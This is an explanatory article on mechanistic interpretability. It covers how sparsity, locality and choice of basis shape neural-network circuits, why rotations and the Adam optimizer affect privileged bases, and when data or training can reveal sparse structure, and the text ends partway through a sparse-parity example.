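# Sparse computation in neural networks: is training for sparsity and locality needed to find it?

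## What do sparsity, locality and basis mean inside a neural network?

A neural network is a program that runs a long chain of simple arithmetic on lists of numbers. Training, rather than a programmer, produces that arithmetic by repeatedly adjusting the network until its outputs fit a large body of examples. The resulting program works, but no one can say how. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to explain how by studying the numbers inside. Many of them hope that the computation is sparse, so that only a small part of the network matters for any one input or task, and a person could read that part. Some researchers train networks under constraints that force them to be sparse. Others believe that ordinary networks already compute sparsely in a coordinate system nobody has written down, and try to find that system.

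### Neurons, layers and transformers

A neuron takes in several numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the products and passes the sum through a simple function called a nonlinearity. A common one is ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The result is the neuron's activation. Weights stay fixed after training, while activations change with every input. A weight is in effect the strength of a connection, so a weight of zero means no connection. Neurons come in layers, and each layer works on the output of earlier ones.

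The activations of a layer form a vector, and the same vector looks different in different coordinate systems. A basis is the set of directions along which one writes the vector as a list of numbers. In the neuron basis, each number is the output of one neuron, just after its nonlinearity. (Because the nonlinearity acts on each of those numbers separately, the architecture singles this basis out, and researchers call it privileged.)

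Most language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each token a vector. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, described everything that follows in terms of the residual stream, the running sum of vectors that every layer reads from and writes to. A transformer block consists of an attention layer and then an MLP layer. If a is the output of the attention layer and m the output of the MLP layer, then after block number i the stream is

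r(i) = r(i−1) + a(i) + m(i)

Each layer only adds to the sum, so what one layer adds stays there for all later layers unless one of them adds its negative.

Attention layers move information between tokens. Each layer has several heads working in parallel. For each token, a head computes how much weight to give each earlier token, then copies over a weighted mix of information from those tokens. An MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layer processes each token separately. It multiplies the token's vector by a weight matrix, applies a nonlinearity to each resulting number, and multiplies by a second matrix to return to the size of the stream. The neurons are between the two matrices, and there are typically four times as many of them as the stream has dimensions.

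### Three kinds of sparsity

"Sparse" means mostly zero, and people use the word for three properties of a neural network. Activation sparsity means few units are active on any one input. Weight sparsity means few weights are nonzero. Interaction sparsity means each unit, in a given basis, affects only a few units in the next layer.

Sparse interactions are the hardest of these to measure. Farnik, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders*, use the Jacobian, a table of slopes that show how much each output changes when each input changes slightly. Many near-zero entries mean sparse interactions. Bushnaq, Heimersheim and colleagues (2024), in *The Local Interaction Basis*, remove the interactions between two layers one at a time, starting with the weakest, and count how many must remain for the network to keep its accuracy.

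A tiny network shows that sparsity, locality and basis can vary separately. It has three inputs, three middle units that only sum their inputs, and three outputs with a ReLU. Nine weights connect the inputs to the middle units, and nine more connect the middle units to the outputs. The table gives four ways of wiring the network, each with the input (1, 3, 5).

| Wiring | Nonzero weights | Output | Outputs each input can affect |
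|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 6 of 18 | (1, 3, 5) | 1 of 3 |
| Funnel | 6 of 18 | (9, 9, 9) | 3 of 3 |
| Scrambled | 18 of 18 | (1, 3, 5) | 1 of 3 |
| Competing | 12 of 18 | (0, 0, 1) | 3 of 3 |

In the straight wiring, each input feeds its own middle unit with weight 1, and that unit feeds its own output. Weights and interactions are sparse, but all three outputs are active. The funnel sends all three inputs into a single middle unit, which feeds all three outputs. It has as few weights as the straight wiring, but every input affects every output.

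The scrambled wiring has no zero weights. In both steps, each unit passes on its value with weight 1/3 to its counterpart and with weight −2/3 to the other two units. After the first step, the middle units hold −5, −3 and −1, each a mixture of all the inputs. The second step undoes the mixture exactly, so changing the first input changes the first output and no other output. The interactions between inputs and outputs are as sparse as they could be, but a list of the nonzero weights would not show this.

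In the competing wiring, each output adds its own input and subtracts the other two. If no input is negative, at most one output can be active, so activations are sparse. Interactions are dense because every input raises one output and lowers the other two.

Real models can likewise be sparse in one sense and dense in another. Mixture-of-experts models run only a few of their many blocks on any one token, but *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025) classes them as weight-dense because almost all their weights are nonzero. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a network that learns to rewrite activations as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Farnik and colleagues point out that placing an SAE on each side of an MLP layer can give sparse activations at both ends while the dependencies between them remain dense. Real models also have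 a counterpart to the scrambled wiring. One transformer layer writes to the residual stream through one matrix, and a later layer reads from it through another. The product of those matrices, which Elhage and colleagues call virtual weights, connects the two layers.

### Locality and inductive bias

Locality concerns the length of connections, so it is defined only when the units have positions. *Seeing is Believing* (Liu, Gan and Tegmark, 2023) places each neuron at a point in a plane and, during training, penalizes every connection by the absolute value of its weight times its length. If the layers have zero width, there is no sideways distance between neurons, and the penalty becomes an ordinary one on the size of the weights, which encourages sparsity without locality.

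The tiny network can illustrate this as well. Put the units of each layer at positions 1, 2 and 3. The straight wiring then covers no sideways distance. Now let input 1 feed middle unit 3, input 2 feed unit 1 and input 3 feed unit 2, with the reverse connections leading back to the outputs. The network still has six weights and still computes the same thing, but its connections now span 2 + 1 + 1 = 4 steps sideways on the way in and 4 on the way out. It is equally sparse and less local. (People also say "local" when a capability sits in a small number of units, wherever those units are. Functional locality is a better name for that.)

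Straight, crossed and scrambled wirings give identical outputs for every possible input, so no amount of data can favor one over the others. Whatever determines which one training produces is an inductive bias, meaning something in the architecture, the loss or the training procedure that makes some solutions more likely than others that fit equally well. The idea goes back to a 1980 definition by Tom Mitchell, quoted in *AI Biases as Asymmetries* (2025). Mitchell was describing learners that agree on the training examples and differ on new cases, but the idea extends easily to networks that give the same output for every input and differ only in their internal wiring.

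Every network has such biases, even if nobody added them to make it readable. *Relational inductive biases, deep learning, and graph networks* (2018) lists locality as the built-in bias of convolutional layers, the kind used for images, and also counts weight decay, dropout and the choice of optimiser as biases. The choice of bias matters. Weight decay penalises the sum of the squared weights, which is 6 for both the straight wiring and the scrambled one, so it does not favour either. A penalty on the sum of absolute values favours the straight wiring, because that sum is 6 for the straight wiring and 10 for the scrambled one. Separating the straight wiring from the crossed one requires a penalty on connection length.

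### Circuits and how to test them

*Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) introduced the word "circuit" for a subgraph of a network, made up of a set of units and the weights that connect them. One of its examples is a neuron in the image classifier InceptionV1 that detects cars. The neuron's weights show that it responds to windows in the upper part of its field of view and wheels at the bottom. The size of a unit varies between papers. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) allows whole attention or MLP layers as nodes, while Gao and colleagues count every neuron and channel as a node and every nonzero weight as an edge. Circuit sizes from different papers are therefore hard to compare.

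A circuit is a hypothesis about which parts of a network produce a behaviour. Researchers usually test it by ablation, which means replacing a unit's activation with a fixed value and observing what changes. Zero is the simplest value, but it can put the rest of the network into a state that never arises in normal use, so many researchers use the unit's average activation instead. Ablating everything outside the circuit tests whether the circuit is sufficient for the behaviour, while ablating the circuit itself tests whether it is necessary.

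Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, turned the two tests into scores, and Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, use the same ones. Let m be a number that measures the behaviour, averaged over a set of prompts. Write m(M) for its value in the full model, m(∅) for its value when every unit under study is ablated, m(C) when only the circuit is left running, and m(M∖C) when only the circuit is ablated. Then

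faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

completeness = (m(M∖C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0. Completeness measures how much of the behaviour remains without the circuit, so a lower score is better, despite the name.

For example, a model completing "The parents" should prefer "are" to "is". Let m be its score for "are" minus its score for "is". Suppose m is 4.0 for the full model, 0.5 for the fully ablated model, 3.65 with only the circuit running, and 1.2 with only the circuit ablated. Faithfulness is then (3.65 − 0.5) / (4.0 − 0.5) = 0.9, and completeness is (1.2 − 0.5) / (4.0 − 0.5) = 0.2. The circuit alone reproduces 90% of the behaviour, but the rest of the model still produces 20% without it.

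A circuit can be faithful and still leave completeness high if the network has a second route to the same answer. *Sparse Transformer* (2026), which computes similar scores from the probability of the next word, reports this for some of its prompts. As a control, it also reports that ablating 11 random neurons in its model left the probability at about 99.8% of its former value.

Faithfulness can also exceed 1, when the units outside the circuit work against the answer. In *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024), one circuit scored 0.20, meaning it recovered a fifth of the effect under study. Another scored 3.48, meaning it produced about three and a half times the whole model's effect. That circuit does not describe the model better than one scoring 1 would.

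The completeness score is also a shortcut. According to *Sheaf Discovery with Joint Computation Graph Pruning and Flexible Granularity* (2024), Wang and colleagues' original 2022 definition required the circuit and the full model to behave alike after any subset of the circuit's units was removed from both. A circuit of 20 units has about a million subsets, so in practice researchers remove the whole circuit once. The same paper objects to faithfulness scores based on raw score differences and instead measures how often the isolated circuit gets the task right. Several earlier methods did poorly on that measure.

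A circuit must also be small to be interesting, because the full model is trivially faithful to itself. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) notes that smaller circuits tend to be less faithful.

### Why sparsity matters, and what is in dispute

People want small circuits because a person can follow only a few connections at a time. Tracing an output back through three layers means checking 64 paths if every unit depends on four others, and 64 billion if every unit depends on 4,000. Neurons that respond to several unrelated things make tracing harder. Olah and colleagues found one in InceptionV1 that responds to cat faces, fronts of cars and cat legs. They observed that when two connected neurons each have five meanings, the single weight between them stands for 25 connections that no one can consider separately. One suspected cause of such neurons is superposition,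 in which a layer represents more features than it has dimensions.

Whether ordinary networks allow anything better depends on three questions, which are easy to run together:

1. Does the network compute sparsely?
2. Does some basis show it?
3. Can a method find that basis without inventing it?

The scrambled wiring shows why these questions need separate answers. It computes sparsely from input to output, but the activations of its individual middle units don't reveal this, although a suitable change of coordinates would. Someone with only those activations would need a method for finding the coordinates and a reason to trust the result. Gao and colleagues worry that circuits in a learned basis may partly reflect the abstractions the researchers chose, as well as the model.

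In 2020, Olah and colleagues hoped that researchers could either "unfold" a trained network into units with single meanings or train networks that never mix meanings within a unit.

Training for sparsity changes the model. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) describes the idea as a bet that a network with many more neurons, each with only a few dozen connections, will be simpler to understand. Liu and colleagues make a similar bet that short connections will help. Researchers then interpret the neurons directly. The drawback is that this requires a new model, and Gao and colleagues say their sparse models are extremely inefficient to train and run and unlikely ever to match the most capable systems.

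Searching for sparsity after training means leaving the model unchanged and looking for a better description of it. SAEs do this for activations, and transcoders, which are sparse stand-ins trained to predict a layer's output from its input, do it for whole layers. Bushnaq and colleagues look for a change of coordinates rather than an enlarged dictionary. Arora and colleagues study the neurons themselves and argue that earlier work measured them at the wrong point in the layer. A learned dictionary only approximates the model. The SAEs that Marks and colleagues trained left between 1 and 15% of the variance in the activations unexplained.

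## How can a change of basis hide or create sparsity?

The entries of a weight matrix depend on the coordinates in which someone writes it, and so does the number of zeros. Consider a map that triples its first input and passes on its second unchanged. Its matrix, diag(3, 1), has rows (3, 0) and (0, 1), so two of its four entries are nonzero. Now turn the axes of both input and output by 45 degrees. If R is the matrix of that rotation and Rᵀ the matrix that undoes it, the same map becomes

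R · diag(3, 1) · Rᵀ = the matrix with rows (2, 1) and (1, 2)

None of these entries is zero, but the map still stretches one direction by 3 and leaves the perpendicular direction unchanged. In the new coordinates, those directions are (1, 1), which goes to (3, 3), and (1, −1), which stays the same. Anyone who saw only the second matrix would think the inputs were entangled, until they tried the sum and difference of the two coordinates and found that the map acts on each separately.

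The scrambled wiring described earlier hides its structure in the same way. Its matrix of thirds is a reflection, which preserves all lengths and angles just as a rotation does. (From here on, "rotation" covers both.)

### Why a diagonal matrix is not yet a finding

Any dense matrix can be made sparse by changing the bases of its inputs and outputs, so a sparse form found this way isn't evidence of hidden structure. The singular value decomposition writes any matrix W as UΣVᵀ, where U and V are rotations and Σ is diagonal. If the inputs are expressed in the basis formed by the columns of V, and the outputs in the basis formed by the columns of U, W becomes Σ. For example, a 1,000 by 1,000 matrix of random numbers has no hidden structure, but this change of basis reduces its million nonzero entries to at most 1,000.

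Counting the adjustable angles shows why this always works. An n by n matrix has n(n−1) off-diagonal entries. A rotation in n dimensions has n(n−1)/2 adjustable angles, so two rotations have just enough to make every off-diagonal entry zero. If the same two bases are used for two different matrices, there are twice as many entries to remove but no more angles, so in general no pair of bases makes both matrices diagonal.

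Layers with nonlinearities pose this harder problem. In a ReLU layer, each pattern of active and inactive neurons gives a different linear map from input to output. Ten neurons allow up to 1,024 patterns, and one pair of bases has to make the map sparse for every pattern that occurs. Stacking layers adds a constraint, because each layer's output basis is also the next layer's input basis.

Zhao, Walters and Yu (2025), in *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces*, survey the changes of weights that leave a network's function intact. For two consecutive linear layers, we can multiply the first by any invertible matrix g and the second by its inverse without changing their product. In a stack of invertible linear layers of any depth, we can therefore turn every matrix but the last into the identity, then choose output coordinates that turn the last one into the identity too. Sparsity is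 informative only when each layer uses the same basis for many inputs and there are nonlinearities between the layers.

Bushnaq and colleagues note that the singular value decomposition of the Jacobian always gives the sparsest interactions for a single data point. For a whole dataset, they stacked the Jacobians of all data points into one tall matrix and used its singular vectors, a choice they call a guess. On small image classifiers, this basis always needed fewer interactions than principal component analysis (PCA), which picks the directions of greatest variance. Keeping about 25 interactions between each pair of layers preserved accuracy, but these classifiers were weak and got fewer than half of their test images right. On the language model GPT2-small, the new basis did barely better than PCA. In either basis, they could remove 80 to 95% of interactions before the loss rose by 0.1,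 which they consider a relatively large increase.

### Which parts of a transformer rotate freely

When a layer has an elementwise nonlinearity such as ReLU, rotating its values before the nonlinearity and undoing the rotation afterwards can change the output. For example, ReLU turns (1, −1) into (1, 0). Rotating (1, −1) by 45 degrees first gives (√2, 0), which ReLU leaves unchanged, and rotating back gives (1, −1) instead of (1, 0). The scrambled wiring worked only because its middle units had no nonlinearity. With a ReLU, their values of −5, −3 and −1 would all have become zero, and the output would have been zero too.

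A few changes of basis do leave the network's output the same. According to Zhao and colleagues' survey, one can reorder neurons that share a nonlinearity. With ReLU, one can also multiply a neuron's incoming weights by a positive number and divide its outgoing weights by the same number, and with the S-shaped function tanh, one can flip the signs of both sets of weights. None of these changes affects the number of zeros. The neuron basis is privileged in the sense that the architecture fixes it except for changes that don't affect sparsity.

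The residual stream has no such nonlinearity acting on it. Ashkboos, Gennari do Nascimento and colleagues (2024), in *SliceGPT*, proved that one can rotate it without changing the model's output. Take any rotation Q. Apply Q to the embedding and to every matrix that writes to the stream, and apply Qᵀ to every matrix that reads from it, including the final one that produces the output. The stream then carries xQ instead of x, and a layer with reading matrix W computes

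(xQ)(QᵀW) = xW

Every neuron receives exactly the same input as it did without the rotation. *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) likewise notes that the rotation cancels before the nonlinearity and is reapplied after it.

Normalization complicates this a little. Transformers rescale the stream before each layer reads it, many with RMSNorm, which divides a vector by its overall size. Rotations don't change that size. LayerNorm, an older method, first subtracts the average of the coordinates, which singles out the direction in which all coordinates are equal. *KroQuant* (2026) tested both with a random rotation in 64 dimensions. RMSNorm's result differed by about two millionths, which is rounding error, and LayerNorm's differed by up to 0.92. Ashkboos and colleagues avoid this problem by folding the subtraction into the neighboring matrices.

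Most models also multiply the normalized stream by learned gains, one per coordinate. Sweeney (2026), in *Signed-Permutation Coordinate Transport for RMSNorm Transformers*, showed that if the gains stay where they are, RMSNorm models generally allow only reordering and sign flips of the coordinates. If the gains are folded into the next matrices, every rotation becomes possible again, so whether the stream has a privileged basis depends partly on where the gains are stored. Even reordering can invalidate a claim about what a particular numbered coordinate does, though not a claim that ten coordinates suffice. When Sweeney relabeled coordinates in a way that preserved the effects of interventions to within 0.0001, none of the ten most important coordinates kept its number.

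Attention heads allow more changes of basis than neurons do. In *GaugeQuant*, Bento and Seabra (2026) explain that a head's output is a weighted sum of value vectors, so the next matrix can undo a rotation of those vectors. Queries and keys, the vectors a head compares to compute attention weights, are more constrained in models with rotary position encoding. This encoding rotates pairs of coordinates by an angle that depends on the token's position, and only rotations within those pairs are compatible with it. In a head with 128 dimensions, this leaves 64 free angles instead of 8,128. Without rotary encoding, any invertible map between queries and keys is allowed, according to Zhao and colleagues' survey. *Identifiable Equivariant Networks are Layerwise Equivariant* (2026) likewise finds that any invertible map can be applied to a head's output, whereas a neuron can only be rescaled. It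 leaves open whether a deep network with nonlinear attention allows any other changes.

Engineers use these rotations both to concentrate activations and to spread them out. Ashkboos and colleagues align the stream with its principal components and drop the least important ones, removing up to 25% of the parameters of LLAMA-2 70B while keeping 99% of its performance on standard tasks. *La RoSA* (2025) rotates each layer to make its activations sparser. *QuaRot* (2024) uses rotations to spread out large activations, because a few extreme values make it hard to store numbers in four bits. Bento and Seabra learn rotations for the same purpose. In a small Qwen model, their rotation left perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, at 9.56. After the weights were rounded to four bits, perplexity was 16.76 with the rotation and 27.69 without it. The same function can therefore have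 more concentrated or more even activations depending on the coordinates, so counting large values in a rotatable part of the network partly measures the choice of coordinates.

Circuit size also depends on the choice of basis. Arora and colleagues traced one grammatical behavior through neuron activations and through MLP outputs, which come one matrix multiplication later and have no privileged basis. The circuits in the activations were about 100 times smaller than those in the outputs.

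### The outliers that should not have been there

If a transformer's residual stream has no special coordinates, a feature should point in an arbitrary direction and contribute about 1/√d of its size to each of d coordinates. But in real models, Tim Dettmers found coordinates with values up to 20 times larger than any other. *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* (Elhage, Lasenby and Olah, 2023), a study at the AI company Anthropic, investigated why these outliers lined up with the axes.

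They trained a model with 200 million parameters and a stream of 1,280 coordinates, of which 20 to 60 showed outliers in a typical layer. To measure alignment without picking a threshold, they used kurtosis, the average fourth power of the deviations from the mean divided by the squared variance. Numbers from a normal distribution have a kurtosis of 3, and heavy tails push it up. If features point in random directions, the coordinates of an activation should look normally distributed. The kurtosis was far above 3 in the model's own coordinates and almost exactly 3 after a random rotation. (The test works in one direction only, since a kurtosis of 3 doesn't prove that no basis is privileged.)

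The researchers then ruled out some possible causes of the outliers. Replacing LayerNorm with a version that works identically in every rotated basis didn't remove them. Rotating the trained model hardly changed its loss, so the forward pass didn't depend on how computers round numbers in particular coordinates. The researchers also trained a model in which every layer read from and wrote to the residual stream through the same random rotation. It learned just as well. The stream had a kurtosis of 3, but the heavy tails reappeared in the coordinates inside the layers, where the weights were stored.

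The remaining possible cause was the optimizer, Adam. Plain gradient descent moves the weights in proportion to the gradient, whatever the coordinates. Adam divides the step for each weight by a running estimate of the size of that weight's gradients, so its updates depend on the coordinates in which the weights are stored. The researchers concluded only provisionally that Adam was the cause, because they had not trained a model without it.

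*From Attention to Activation* (Kaul, Ma and colleagues, 2024) found a kurtosis of 140 with Adam, 70 with the related optimizer RMSProp and about 3 with stochastic gradient descent. The gradient-descent model also predicted text worst, so outliers might still come with better models. Caples and Neuhaus, in *adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*, addressed this in a model of 12 million parameters by running gradient descent until it reached the same loss as Adam, which took about 16 times as many steps. Excess kurtosis (kurtosis minus 3) passed 100 with Adam and stayed near 0 with gradient descent.

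In their most convincing experiment, Kaul and colleagues keep Adam but change the coordinates it works in. Their OrthoAdam rotates the gradients before Adam computes its running averages, and the outliers disappear with no loss of performance. *Understanding and Minimising Outlier Features in Neural Network Training* (2024) adds evidence that the size of the effect can be tuned. It reports smaller outliers after an increase in epsilon, a constant that weakens Adam's scaling of individual weights. Together, these results largely settle the question the 2023 study left open.

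Adam's coordinates can also help training. *Adam Exploits ℓ∞-geometry of Loss Landscape via Coordinate-wise Adaptivity* (2024) randomly rotated the parameters of a small GPT-2 and found that Adam trained it significantly worse. The Anthropic model with a rotated residual stream performed no worse, so Adam apparently benefits from the coordinates of some parts of a network but not from those of the stream.

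The optimizer can affect which function a network learns. In *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does*, Singh (2026) started with two transformers that computed the same function and differed only by a rotation applied to both queries and keys. They continued to compute the same function when trained with gradient descent. With Adam, they diverged at the first step, and by the end of training the products of their query and key matrices differed by 56%. The only rotations that don't affect Adam are those that reorder the coordinates or flip their signs.

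Alignment with the axes is therefore weak evidence that a coordinate is meaningful. Kaul and colleagues suspect that the outlier coordinates don't correspond to any feature of the text, because the same coordinates stand out whatever the input.

### When can data identify a hidden basis?

If neither the architecture nor the optimizer reveals the right basis, the activations might. Suppose they are mixtures x = As, where s is a vector of hidden sources, A is an unknown invertible matrix, and we observe only x. Whether we can recover A depends on how the sources are distributed.

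Two independent normal (Gaussian) sources of equal variance form a round cloud of points. The cloud looks the same after any rotation, so no amount of data can reveal the original axes. Two independent sources spread evenly between −1 and 1 fill a square. Rotating the square by 45 degrees turns it into a diamond, whose coordinates are no longer independent, because when one is at its maximum, the other must be zero. PCA can't distinguish the square from the diamond, because the coordinates are uncorrelated in both, but independent component analysis can. Pierre Comon proved in 1994 that if the sources are independent and at most one of them is Gaussian, the data determine the mixing matrix A up to the order and scale of the sources.

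Comon's theorem covers as many sources as dimensions. Sparse coding allows more, and assumes that each activation is a weighted sum of at most k directions from a larger dictionary. With k = 1 and three directions in a plane, all the data lie on three lines through the origin, and these lines give the dictionary directions. With k = 2, every point in the plane is a weighted sum of any two of the directions, so the data can't be used to identify which three were used.

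Hillar and Sommer (2011), in *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?*, give conditions under which the dictionary and the codes are unique up to such harmless changes. This line of work requires that two different codes with at most k nonzero entries never produce the same activation. Equivalently, any 2k directions must be linearly independent, so k can be at most half the number of dimensions. The codes must also vary enough. If two directions only ever occur together, in varying amounts, any other two directions in the same plane describe the activations equally well.

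When the conditions hold, any method that reconstructs the data within the sparsity limit has found the original dictionary, regardless of how it searched. *On the uniqueness and stability of dictionaries for sparse representation* (2016) extends this result to noisy data, where errors in the dictionary stay in proportion to the noise. It also shows that some uniqueness remains even if the recovered dictionary has too many directions.

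Both kinds of theorem assume linear mixing, and without that assumption the guarantee no longer holds. Francesco Locatello and colleagues proved in 2019 that unsupervised disentanglement, the recovery of separate factors such as an object's color and position from unlabeled data, is impossible in general. The reason is that we can take independent factors with any smooth distributions, stretch each one separately until it is Gaussian, rotate the result, and undo the stretching. Every new coordinate then mixes the old factors, yet the new coordinates are independent and have exactly the same distribution as the old ones. Choosing between the two sets therefore requires an assumption about the model or the data.

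Trained networks may break several of the assumptions that the positive results need. Features of language are far from independent. A text that mentions Paris is more likely to mention France, and any text about dogs is also about animals. Some features aren't sparse either. Every token has a position, for example, and Bushnaq and colleagues found four directions in GPT2-small in which token position explained about 97% of the variance. Two of these directions trace a sine and a cosine of the position. Together they form a circle, which has no natural axes, because shifting the starting point of both waves rotates the pair into an equally good one.

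All of these theorems also recover only the directions that generated the activations, and a network may compute with other directions or ignore some of these. In five small transformers that Bushnaq and colleagues trained to add numbers modulo 113, PCA of the middle layer gave around 14 directions that seemed irrelevant to the output. Their own basis, which accounts for effects on the next layer, gave three such directions.

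### More freedom makes sparsity easier to find

The possible changes of basis can be ordered by how much they allow. The counts below are for a layer with 1,000 coordinates.

| Change of basis | Adjustable numbers | What it can always make sparse |
|---|---|---|
| Reordering and rescaling | 1,000 | Nothing |
| Rotation | 499,500 | Any single linear map |
| Invertible linear map | 1,000,000 | Any stack of invertible linear layers |
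| Overcomplete dictionary | 1,000 per direction | Any fixed set of activations |
| Unrestricted nonlinear map | No limit | Almost any computation |

Reordering and rescaling never turn a nonzero weight into zero, so if a network is sparse in its neuron basis, the sparsity wasn't created by searching for a basis. Rotations can create zeros, but they must preserve lengths and angles. Weight decay doesn't favor any rotation over another, as Bento and Seabra point out. General invertible maps can also stretch and skew.

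Sparse autoencoders learn overcomplete dictionaries, which have more directions than the layer has dimensions. A larger dictionary gives more freedom to create sparsity. If every recorded activation had its own direction, each could be coded with a single nonzero entry, but the dictionary would only store the data and would do badly on new activations. Unrestricted nonlinear maps give even more freedom, because they can do the network's computation themselves, so the connections that remain are simple.

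A sparse description is evidence about a network only if the same search would probably have failed on a network without sparse structure. The singular value decomposition can make any single matrix diagonal, so finding a diagonal form this way tells us nothing about the network. Sparsity in the neuron basis is strong evidence, because it would be very unlikely in a randomly rotated layer.

The narrow classes can instead miss sparsity that exists. Reordering cannot unscramble the wiring, and rotating a plane cannot give three directions an axis each. The poor result on GPT2-small does not rule out sparsity, because Bushnaq and colleagues tried one linear basis per layer, with no more directions than dimensions, and chose it by a rule they had not proved to be the best. A better linear basis might exist, and an overcomplete dictionary might succeed where every linear basis fails.

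## Do networks trained without constraints learn sparse algorithms?

We don't know what a sparse solution to most language tasks would look like, so we can't check whether a language model has found one. For a few artificial tasks, researchers know the sparse solution in advance. They can train an ordinary network on one of these tasks, with no pressure towards few or short connections, and check whether it learns that solution. Learning theory gives some reason to expect the network to do badly.

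### What it costs to have no preference

Suppose a label depends on one input out of 1,000, and the learner doesn't know which one. Ng (2004), in *Feature selection, L1 vs. L2 regularization, and rotational invariance*, asked how many examples a learner needs in this situation. The model was logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of the inputs into a probability. Training penalized large weights, either by their absolute values (the L1 penalty) or by their squares (the L2 penalty, or weight decay).

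Ng proved that with the L1 penalty, the number of examples needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of irrelevant inputs, so going from a thousand irrelevant inputs to a million only about doubles the examples needed. With the L2 penalty, the number of examples can grow in proportion to the number of irrelevant inputs, so the same increase can require a thousand times as many. Ng also compared the two penalties in an experiment with 100 training examples and one relevant input. Adding up to 1,000 inputs hardly affected the L1 learner, but the L2 learner's error rapidly approached 50%, which is no better than random guessing.

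The linear growth in required data applies to every rotation-invariant learner, one whose predictions stay the same when all the training and test inputs are rotated in the same way. An L2 penalty (weight decay) is compatible with rotation invariance because it favors no rotation over another, but an L1 penalty isn't, as the straight and scrambled wirings showed. A rotation-invariant learner can't favor a label that depends on input 1 over a label that depends on a particular mixture of all 1,000 inputs. There are vastly more mixtures than single inputs, and the learner needs data to rule them out.

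Many ordinary neural networks are rotation-invariant too. A neuron in the first layer receives an input x only through the weighted sum w·x, which doesn't change if x and w rotate together. The gradient for w is x multiplied by a number that depends only on such sums, so each training step moves the rotated weights in the rotated direction. Only the starting weights could break the symmetry, and independent Gaussian weights have no preferred direction. Li, Zhang and Arora (2020), in *Why Are Convolutional Nets More Sample-Efficient than Fully-Connected Nets?*, sorted common training choices by their symmetries. For rotations, the result is roughly this:

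| Part of the setup | Keeps rotation invariance | Breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| First layer | Fully connected | Convolutional |
| Starting weights | Independent Gaussian | Independent but not Gaussian |
| Optimizer | Gradient descent, with or without momentum | Adam, AdaGrad |
| Penalty | None or L2 | L1 |

*A case where a spindly two-layer linear network whips any neural network* (Warmuth, Kotłowski and Amid, 2020) describes a task with d inputs and d examples, all perpendicular to one another, in which the label is one of the inputs. Always predicting zero gives a squared loss of 1. After k examples, any rotation-invariant network has an expected loss of at least 1 − k/(d−1), however deep it is. This is because the examples can be rotated so that each has a single nonzero coordinate, in a different place for each example. In that form, the examples already seen give no information about the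 others, so the network can do no better than memorize.

The "spindly" network in the same paper avoids this problem by replacing each weight with two in series, so that w becomes u·v, or u² in the simplest version. The network can't compute anything new, but it trains differently. Gradient descent on u changes w = u² at a rate proportional to w, so weights that have grown a little grow faster, and the rest stay near zero. The loss after k examples is about (log d)/k. With 1,024 inputs and 512 examples, the ordinary network's loss is at least 0.5, while the spindly network's is on the order of 0.01.

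These bounds lapse once there are as many examples as inputs, as there usually are in practice. Warmuth, Kotłowski and colleagues (2024), in *Noise misleads rotation invariant algorithms on sparse targets*, closed this gap by adding noise to the labels. Suppose a learner sees m·d examples, and the noise has variance σ². The error of any rotation-invariant learner, beyond what the noise makes unavoidable, is then at least

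(d−1)/d · σ²/(σ² + m)

Learners whose weights grow multiplicatively, such as the spindly network, have an error smaller by a factor of about d/log d, where d is the number of inputs. For 1,024 inputs, this factor is about 150, ignoring constants.

The proof requires inputs whose distribution looks the same in every direction, and real data aren't like that. So Warmuth and colleagues also trained networks with two hidden layers on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothes. The ordinary and spindly versions both classified 85% of test images correctly. When they added one noise pixel for every real pixel, the spindly network stayed at 85% and the ordinary one fell to 71%.

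The theorem doesn't apply to transformers because people train them with Adam, but that doesn't bias them toward sparsity. Warmuth and colleagues worked out the whole course of training for some simple linear problems and found that Adam and its relative AdaGrad curved away from the sparse solution and fitted the noise before the signal. Whether this also happens in deep networks is an open question.

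These results all concern how many training examples a network needs, and sparsity in the inputs as given. A network with enough data may still reach a sparse solution, and the results don't rule out sparse connections between its hidden units.

### Sparse parity

In a sparse parity task, each input is a row of n random values, each +1 or −1. The label is the product of k of them, and the learner has to work out which k. With n = 50 and k = 3, there are 19,600 possible triples. Twenty examples would nearly always be enough to identify the right one, since any wrong triple has only about a one in a million chance of matching all 20 labels. The search is hard because a guess with two of the three positions right matches the labels exactly half the time, as does a guess with none right, so a learner that tests guesses can't tell when it is getting closer.

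In *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022) tested 15 network configurations on this task, with n up to 30 and k from 2 to 4. Nothing in the networks or their starting weights favored sparse functions. For every combination of network, distribution of starting weights, loss function and batch size, there was at least one learning rate at which at least 5 of 25 trials reached perfect accuracy within 100,000 steps. The number of steps grew roughly as n to a power proportional to k, which is close to the theoretical minimum for methods of this kind.

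Barak and colleagues found that the gradient points towards the right inputs from the start, even though in most runs the loss stayed flat for a long time and then suddenly dropped. A random search would sometimes find the answer early, but none of a million trials of one setup did, which suggests that training was not searching at random.

A small case shows how. Take five inputs, let the label be x₁·x₂, and start with a single ReLU neuron whose five weights are all 1. The neuron is active when most of the inputs are +1. Use a loss that falls as the output agrees more with the label. Gradient descent then changes weight i in proportion to the average of

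label · xᵢ · (1 if the neuron is active, otherwise 0)

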